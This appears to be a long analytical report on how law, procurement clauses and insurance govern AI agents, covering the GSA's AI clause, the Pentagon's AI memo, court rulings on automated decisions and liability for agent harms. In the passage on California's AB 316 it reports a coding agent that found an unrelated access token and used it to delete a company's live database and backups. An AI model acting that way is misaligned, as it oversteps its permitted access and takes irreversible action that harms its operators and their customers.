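*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) reports that the final clause expressly covers agentic systems. It excludes AI that contractors use only internally, so a consultant does not have to report every use of a chatbot. But the exclusion also applies to an agent that a contractor uses internally on a government project, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

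Agencies now have the right to suspend an agent without first pointing to a performance problem, which makes it easier to give the agent some authority and take it back later. But suspension cannot recover payments already made, and an agency that has lost the staff who used to do the work may be reluctant to suspend the agent.

The seven-day notice gives the agency limited protection because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 payments per working day and a new model doubles the rate of harmful ones from one to two in 1,000. If the contractor takes two weeks to notice and another week to report it, the agency will have made 15,000 payments, including 15 more harmful ones than with the old model. At £10,000 each, as in the earlier example, those 15 cost £150,000 even though the contractor met the deadline.

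Contractors say they often can't give advance notice of model changes. The Coalition argued in August that a company building on someone else's model has no leverage to demand such notice and may learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The final clause partly reflects this argument. Zava reports that when an outside provider retires a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the provider's notice and must make best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

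Vetting has moved in the same direction. In March, the contractor was responsible for the compliance of any outside company whose AI it used. The June draft required due diligence on companies in four roles. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the contractor could show this diligence either by passing on the clause's terms or by collecting signed statements of compliance. Under the final version, Wiley reports, contractors must make best efforts to check the subcontractors they select and oversee, document the work, and report material violations within 72 hours. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause.

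The Coalition also proposed that GSA negotiate directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those whose terms it accepts. This seems better than making each contractor negotiate separately. GSA has more bargaining power than most of its suppliers, and the duty to give notice would fall on the company that knows when its model is about to change. But a short list could favour large companies and make agencies more dependent on them.

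The clause also lets agencies run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it, so they don't have to rely entirely on notices. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. An agency that tested its payments agent every night could find a harmful change well before the notice arrived. But an agency without test cases or people to run them would benefit little from this right.

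The same right to test worries some civil-society groups, because the tests may look for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as bias and safety. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause much less open to political misuse than the drafts, but still saw some room for an official to pressure a vendor. The right to suspend at any time adds to that pressure because it makes the vendor, as well as the agent, easier to control.

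### What happened to the "any lawful" licence

The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, but would not have required the vendor to retrain the model. A vendor might therefore have had to remove a filter that blocked certain requests, but could have left in place refusals the model had learned in training.

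These terms affect delegation because a vendor's use policy is one of the limits on what an agent will do for its deployer. Without that policy, the remaining limits are the law, the agency's own rules and whatever the model has been trained to refuse.

In June, GSA dropped the broad licence and limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. Lawyers disagree about whether GSA also dropped the ban on refusals. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) says that both terms were removed, while Letson and colleagues list the ban among the provisions that stayed. Will's account of the October changes does not mention GSA restoring the broad licence.

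The nine-page March draft does not list any actions that an agent may not take alone. The contractor only has to give the government a way to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did. When the agency grants access, it decides what the agent may do, as a private firm does.

### The Pentagon treats delay as the greater risk

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, took the opposite approach in an AI strategy memo dated January 9. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He called bureaucratic barriers leftovers from older technology and ways of fighting, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

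Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a Barrier Removal Board, which would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Two of the memo's seven lead projects develop agents, one for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and the other for office work.

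The Pentagon's target of putting new models into use within 30 days of public release can conflict with GSA's approach to replacement models. Under the GSA clause, contractors should try to give agencies at least 30 days to evaluate a major new version. The Pentagon can meet its target without cutting testing short only if vendors provide access before public release or testing is quick and largely automatic.

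Hegseth's reasoning has some merit. In Aghion and Tirole's model, refusing a proposal yields zero, but a military that refuses useful tools while an adversary adopts them may end up worse off than before. In the earlier example with one disaster per 1,000 decisions, blind approval lost about 0.1B per case. If each refusal lost more than that, blind approval would be the better policy even with the disasters.

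However, the memo does not estimate the harm from delay or from mistakes, and both vary greatly between uses. An agent that drafts a travel claim can do little damage, and the delay in approving it may well do more harm than its mistakes. An agent that helps select targets can cause deaths, yet the same demand for speed applies to it.

A George Washington University critique argues that the memo treats governance itself as a blocker. The memo's list of blockers supports this, since it includes authorities to operate, testing and evaluation, and certification. The department would use testing to find out whether an agent's failure rate is low enough to justify the speed. The metrics Hegseth requested cover deployment speed, usage, mission impact and model objectivity, but include no specific measure of errors. He also wanted usage and mission impact to be the main basis for future funding,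 which gives programme managers a reason to deploy widely and less reason to look for failures.

Some barriers deserve removal. If one office has already assessed a system's security, repeating the assessment in a second office adds delay and little information, and the memo sensibly encourages offices to accept each other's authorizations. Whether the board does more good than harm depends on which requirements it waives. The memo does not require it to publish its waivers or the reasons for them, so outsiders have no routine way to tell whether it is removing duplicate paperwork or safety tests.

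### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth also gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which already supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon.

Anthropic accepted most military work but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use the models for unlawful surveillance, and that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military acts within the law.

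Anthropic refused to give way, and at the end of February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Soon after this "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls it, GSA released its March draft, which contained its own "any lawful" licence. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

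The Pentagon's best argument is that the government is more accountable to the public than a company is. Voters can remove a government and Congress can investigate it, but neither can do much about a company's use policy, which the company can change at any time. Commanders also need to know before an operation whether an agent will refuse part of it.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" may be a looser limit than it sounds, because many restraints on the military come from the department's own policies rather than from law. For example, a departmental directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. As the memo is worded, the Barrier Removal Board could waive that kind of requirement, but not a term in a vendor's contract. The developer may also know more than the buyer about how its model fails.

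A vendor's refusal is an unreliable safeguard because the government can buy from a competitor with fewer conditions. A refusal restrains the buyer only if competitors' models are clearly worse or competitors insist on similar terms. Limits meant to hold whichever vendor wins the contract have to come from legislation or the buyer's own rules.

### The European model clauses

The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI are voluntary templates for public bodies, last updated in March 2025. They come in a full version for systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and a lighter one for other systems. The full version includes duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, and gives the buyer the right to audit the supplier.

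GSA's clause applies to products that contain a language model and handle government data. The European templates differ by how the buyer will use the system, so an agent that books meeting rooms would come under lighter terms than one that ranks job applicants. The buyer also writes the system's intended purpose into an annex to the contract.

The annex works best for a system with one stable purpose. An agent bought to summarize benefit applications could start rejecting them after its role in the software changed, and the annex would restrain it only if somebody noticed that its purpose had changed. The templates are also voluntary, so a small municipality can propose the clauses but cannot make a large model provider accept them, which is the problem the Coalition described.

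## Decisions the law reserves for people

When a statute names the person or office that must make a decision, an AI agent has no power to make it, however good the agent is, until legislators change the law. A buyer and a vendor can't renegotiate this limit as they could one in their contract.

US wiretap law shows how strictly courts can enforce such a rule. Under a 1968 statute, only the Attorney General or a specially designated Assistant Attorney General could approve a federal request to a judge for a wiretap. In one narcotics case, the Attorney General's executive assistant approved the request instead. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Giordano* (1974) that prosecutors could not use the evidence from the wiretap. It made no difference whether the assistant had judged the request well, because Congress wanted a particular senior official to be accountable for the decision.

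### Passing on statutory power

Few statutes are that strict, since the head of an agency cannot decide every case personally. US courts generally presume that Congress lets an agency delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not let state regulators make decisions about access to telephone networks that Congress had assigned to the Commission. Under the ruling, an agency may take advice from outsiders, but if it approves that advice without exercising its own judgment, it has delegated the decision to them.

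An AI agent fits neither presumption well, because it is neither an official who can hold and lose an office nor an outside body with its own legal powers. An agency would probably argue that the agent is a tool and that its output is the agency's own decision. That argument becomes weaker as the agency's staff check less of the output.

A related rule limits what agencies can contract out. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it, such as committing the government to a contract. A 2011 White House policy letter applies the idea even to contractors who formally only advise, if their work is so extensive or so close to final that it pre-empts officials' judgement. The letter was written with contractors' employees in mind, so an agency could argue that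 it has bought a product and not hired anyone to decide. That argument would be weak if a vendor's AI agent in effect chose who received grants.

### German limits on automated discretion

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reprinted in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has set two conditions for issuing an administrative act (a binding official decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means. A legal provision must permit it, and the authority must have neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of appreciation (room to judge for itself whether a legal standard is met).

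In their law-journal chapter *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) found only a few practical examples of fully automated decisions, namely broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration. The provision that lets broadcasters automate their notices, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), also applies only where no discretion exists.

A decision without discretion can still be hard. A standard such as "prevailing public interest" may leave the authority only one lawful answer, but finding it takes judgement that simple programs lack. Some scholars want section 35a to exclude these cases too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer see no basis for this in its legislative history. A capable AI agent could therefore lawfully decide such a case if a legal provision allowed it, but could not decide an easy case that involved even a small amount of discretion.

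The German tax code is more flexible and lets tax offices assess returns automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The reason can be a warning from the office's risk-management system, a random check, or a taxpayer's request in a special part of the return. Bavaria went further in 2022 and left both of section 35a's conditions out of its own law. Bavarian authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly and offer people non-digital advice and hearings.

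The legal consequences of breaking section 35a are often mild. Scholars tend to think an act issued without the necessary permission is unlawful but not void, and a court may treat the error as irrelevant. The act is more likely to be void if the law required someone to exercise discretion and nobody did.

A bigger gap in section 35a is that it covers only full automation. German law does little to restrict software that recommends decisions to officials, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and accept whatever the software recommends. An agent can draft every discretionary decision in an office and stay outside section 35a as long as an official issues each one, even if the official never changes a word.

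Austria may also loosen its rules. A 2026 draft law would permit fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure, according to notes published by the Austrian Parliament.

### A letter nobody had decided to send

Where a statute does not mention automation, a court may have to determine whether a computer's output is a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. An official typed details into a template, and the system produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. The official did not read the letter before it was sent. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not yet decided about the interest, and then waived only a very small part.

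In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. All three agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision generally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

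Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the majority's description of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have considered whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to what its official had privately thought.

Under the majority's test, an agency can still use an AI agent, but the agent's letters are less dependable and the people who receive them bear the risk. Kerr's test would put the risk on the agency, which is better placed to check what its system sends. The majority expected such mix-ups to be rare, but that is less reassuring if agents write thousands of letters that no official reads. Parliament can settle the matter by statute, as it did for business names by treating a computer program's decision as the agency's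 own.

### What a board must decide for itself

Company law reserves far fewer decisions for people. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a board directs the company's affairs and every director must be a natural person, so an AI agent cannot be a director. The board may leave daily business to officers, who may use agents. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and from experts they have chosen with reasonable care.

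Directors have to inform themselves before a major decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, largely on the basis of a 20-minute oral presentation. Directors who approved a merger after reading only an agent's summary would risk the same finding. Their financial risk is now smaller, because Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for this kind of carelessness. British directors have a separate statutory duty to exercise independent judgement.

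These duties apply to mergers, share issues and other decisions at the top of a company, so they do not explain why a finance department keeps an agent from paying suppliers.

### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

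Because of the word "solely", an organization might seem able to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

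The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

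In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan and SCHUFA had much of the real authority. The Court attached the legal duties to real authority. A vendor whose agent ranks job applicants or tenants could be in SCHUFA's position, even if its contract describes the product as advice.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer approve of the aim but report a commentator's objection that people may find their rights harder to enforce. It is fairly clear whether a person took part in a decision, but hard to prove how much a score influenced that person. For example, two banks might each follow the score in 95% of cases, one after examining every application and the other by copying the score except when it favours certain customers. It would be impossible to tell them apart from the agreement rate alone. Still, the older test was clear mainly because a signature was enough to satisfy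 it.

In February 2025, the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people can find out the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

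The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions, provided that the organization informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so token human approval should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

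### High-impact AI in US agencies

US federal agencies may base many consequential decisions on AI output if they take precautions. White House memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety or access to things like jobs, credit and public services. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including hiring, benefit claims, medical diagnosis and police risk assessments, but an agency can document why a particular use does not meet the definition.

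For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and collect feedback. When appropriate, it must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency had until April 2026 to document these steps and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

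The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on the particular system and its context, that a requirement would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. The memo does not allow the officer to delegate the waiver decision. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which is a reason to grant waivers generously.

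The Biden administration's memo allowed waivers on the same two grounds as the current one, so Langevin's view in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that the current waiver standard is more permissive is doubtful. Langevin's view that other protections have weakened is better supported. The current memo drops the earlier right to opt out of some AI decisions and no longer requires agencies to notify the people affected.

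Waivers may matter little. Of the four agencies whose plans Langevin examined, the Department of Labor and a court supervision agency expected to need none, and the other two had not disclosed any. An agency needs a waiver only for a use it has classified as high-impact, and it can often avoid that classification.

### How a hiring tool leaves the category

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how agencies could use AI in hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the result.

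OPM acted because it thought agencies were too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, puts the average time to hire at 87 days, against a target of 80. Starr also says HR employees have little incentive to try AI, because they risk accusations of misusing it while other parts of the agency get most of the benefit.

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
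|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés for minimum qualifications | An official evaluates the application documents and justifies the result from them | Officials approve the output without independently reviewing the documents |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers | The official cannot review how the AI produced the score |
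| Checking a file before a job offer | The AI only points out administrative problems, which staff verify | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |

Once a use is outside the category, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test it beforehand, assess its impact or monitor it for harm. The agency must still protect applicants' data, apply veterans' preference correctly, keep auditable records and leave existing routes for reconsideration open. For résumé screening, OPM also requires sampling and quality checks.

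Kupor's test is sound in principle. Like the Court of Justice, he looks at what actually justifies a decision, an inquiry the memo calls "functional, not formal", so a nominal review does not take a tool out of the category. But a proper review uses up much of the time the tool is meant to save. Suppose an official spends ten minutes on each of 300 applications, or 50 hours in total. Reading only a one-minute AI summary of each would take five hours, but the 45 hours saved would be cut from the independent review that keeps the tool out of the category. An AI that helps the official find the relevant lines of a résumé could save some time without replacing that review, though much less than 45 hours.

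The memo makes this tension worse by allowing officials to review "in summary form" how the AI derived a score. It also expects that officials would reach the same result from the source documents, but nobody can know whether they would without reading at least a sample of those documents.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the clearer instructions were generally a positive step. But he was concerned that a tool that summarizes and assesses candidates could strongly affect who gets the job and still escape the safeguards. Agencies had often reasoned in their latest AI inventories that a tool is not high-impact if it does not make the decision directly.

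Who applies the test also matters. In the SCHUFA case, a loan applicant took her complaint to a court. Under M-25-21, the agency that wants to use the tool classifies it, largely from its own description of its workflow, and OPM's memo gives rejected applicants no right to challenge that classification in court. OPM tells agencies to revisit a classification if an audit shows that officials are not reviewing as described, but this protects applicants only if someone carries out the audit.

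### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over the ministries' decisions on tenders and make the tenders free of corruption.

Diella received no ministerial power in law. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers. The president's decree instead gave Rama legal responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister.

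Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. In its first months as "minister" it gave a recorded speech to parliament, but it was not publicly known to have awarded a contract. At the launch, the government did not explain how people would oversee its decisions on tenders.

Diella's title gave it no legal power, but it could gain the kind of power SCHUFA's scores had, without a new law, if procurement officials began to sign whatever ranking of bids it produced. This might remove some opportunities for bribery, since a bidder can't pay software to favor a bid. But a bidder could still bribe the people who write the tender specifications, choose the scoring criteria or maintain the system. If Diella's title led the public to believe that no person was involved, those people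 would receive less scrutiny than before.

### What a human decision is supposed to provide

One reason to keep a person in charge is that someone refused a permit or a benefit can demand the reasons, and a court can check those reasons against the law and the file. An AI agent can also write reasons, but they may not describe what produced its answer. Officials sometimes rationalize too, but a court can question them about it.

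A person can also notice when a rule produces an absurd result in an unusual case and, where the law leaves discretion, correct that result. On appeal, someone with the power to change the outcome can consider an argument that the original process did not allow.

Public decisions also require officials to answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. An AI agent's decisions fall outside this system unless a particular official accepts them as their own.

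The strongest objection is that a nominal signature doesn't provide reasons, a meaningful appeal or accountability. An official who has not read the file can only repeat the agent's reasons. If a second official hears the appeal but relies on the same output, they will probably repeat the mistake. A minister can blame the system, while the vendor blames the official who signed. Because of approval fatigue, a law that requires only a signature may add delay and give a false impression of control.

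This is a good argument against requiring a person to sign a decision, but not against requiring a person to judge the case. Legislators could reserve fewer decisions for people and require the officials who make them to work from the evidence and record their own reasons. They could allow the rest to be automated and guarantee a human hearing to anyone who objects. Utah has already allowed some automation on a trial basis, by letting an AI system renew some prescriptions.

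Germany's tax procedure already works partly this way. If a tax office handled a million routine assessments a year, having officials spend one minute approving each would take about 16,700 hours, and few officials could check anything in a minute. The same hours would give 16,700 taxpayers who disputed their assessments an hour each with an official who could change the result.

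## Who pays when an agent causes harm

An AI agent owns nothing, and no court can order it to pay damages, so a person or an organization always bears the cost of its mistakes. When an agent harms an outsider, such as a customer, the outsider bears the loss unless a court or a settlement makes the deployer pay. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract or from an insurer under a policy. It can also try both if it suffers the loss directly, for example when its agent pays a fraudster.

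### From the customer to the deployer

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference from the bereavement fare.

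In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it remarkable.

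The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have done better. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning extends easily to an agent that issues refunds itself, since the customer is still dealing with the company.

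Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. In May 2026, Munich's regional court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines and hosting services (LG München I, 2026). The court also rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The publisher won an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*), which requires Google to stop repeating the falsehood but does not compensate the publisher.

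An American appeals court reached a different result for an agent that acts on other companies' websites. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued under laws against unauthorized computer access and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it in August. The court found that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (Ballard Spahr, 2026) and relied partly on the fact that the software routed screen information through the user's device.

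The ruling protects vendors more than deployers. A company that sends a purchased agent to other firms' websites is in the user's position, so the access may count as the company's own. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win under two computer-access laws, and did not decide who pays if such an agent orders the wrong goods.

People harmed by an AI tool can sometimes sue its vendor directly. In a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, a court let job applicants' discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the company's screening tool acted as the employers' agent, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Under that theory, rejected applicants could recover damages from the vendor, though the court has not found that Workday discriminated.

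### California closes one defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable. A plaintiff who alleges negligence still has to prove it, and the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company shares the blame.

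*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were stored close enough to be deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

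Suppose a car-rental business had lost bookings and sued PocketOS in California. PocketOS could not have used the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could have shown that the agent broke explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it. The rental business would have replied that PocketOS left a token with the power to delete live data where the agent could find it. The rental business seems to have the better argument, because a careful company would not rely on written rules alone to stop an agent from using access it already has.

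Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly objects to blaming the software. In September 2026 he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa notes that this position is not yet law, and that Ferguson does not want to hold vendors liable for every misuse. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a case against the maker of an AI writing tool because he didn't think the maker was responsible just because customers could use the tool to deceive people.

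### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

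The directive matters less for an office agent than for one that gives medical advice or controls a machine in someone's home. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. If an office agent sends a supplier's payment to the wrong account, the loss is purely financial, and neither the supplier nor the firm that deployed the agent can recover it under the directive.

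*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, also quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the revised directive keeps the limitations that made the 1985 version largely ineffective. The old directive produced few successful claims. Bertolini may be underrating the new rules on evidence, but claimants have not yet used them.

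In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second, broader law, the AI Liability Directive, to deal with claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output, and it would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so people with financial losses or complaints about discrimination must rely on national law, which differs between member states. CSIS notes that British law mostly does not count AI as a product, so a claimant has to prove negligence even for a physical injury.

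### What the vendor's contract leaves behind

A deployer that has compensated a customer will usually try to recover the money from its vendor. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the deployer paid it in the 12 months before the event, and CSIS finds that other leading model companies offer comparable terms. The contracts also typically include no warranty of performance, so the deployer may struggle to recover even the capped amount if the agent simply made a bad choice.

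Suppose the firm with 1,000 supplier payments a day pays its vendor £120,000 a year. In the original example, harmful payments cost £2.5 million a year, so the firm would bear at least 95% of that under the cap. If one failure cost £20 million, the vendor would owe at most 0.6% of it.

The main exception is intellectual property, where leading vendors promise to cover customers sued for infringement. CSIS lists many harms that this promise leaves out, including discrimination, defamation, fraud, regulatory penalties and wrongful acts by an autonomous agent. The promise therefore helps a marketing department that publishes generated images much more than a finance department that lets an agent move money.

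A liability cap in the vendor's contract limits what the deployer can recover from the vendor, but it does not bind the injured customer, who never signed the contract. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns, PYMNTS reports, that courts may also scrutinize disclaimers by a party that designed or controlled the agent. The customer may still prefer to sue the deployer, whose name is on the website and whose staff chose the agent's permissions.

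Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. A model company doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to write menus or release payments, and it charges the same price for both. It may not be able to insure against the extra risk of higher-stakes uses. OpenAI, for example, reportedly has cover of only up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. However, a cap based on fees also protects the vendor when the harm comes from a fault in the model, which the vendor can investigate but the deployer usually can't.

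### Four exclusions from ordinary policies

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI and do not mention it, but they still cover losses involving it where their general wording fits. Lawyers call this coverage "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the early 2000s, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had not priced in. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

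In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. A general liability policy covers claims by outsiders for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own, much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

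| Exclusion | Policies it applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
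| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Directors' and officers' liability, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

The ISO forms define generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an American association of insurance agents. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. The words "arising out of" could extend the exclusions to work in which AI played a small part. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job and later faces a claim about that job.

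Insurers may not win all such disputes. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, by Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, points out that courts read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover. It recommends asking the insurer before renewal to exempt incidental uses of AI.

The three ISO forms make little difference to the payments firm, because a misdirected payment injures nobody and damages no property, so general liability insurance would probably not have covered it even without them. Money lost to a fraudster usually comes under a crime policy, which CSIS says most businesses do not carry.

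Berkley's exclusion is more relevant to how much authority an agent gets, because it applies to directors' and officers' insurance. Shareholders who sue over a disaster may allege that the board was careless to let an agent release payments without approval. The exclusion could leave directors uninsured against that claim, which would give them a personal reason to insist on human approval even where the company could afford the loss.

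### How many policies carry them

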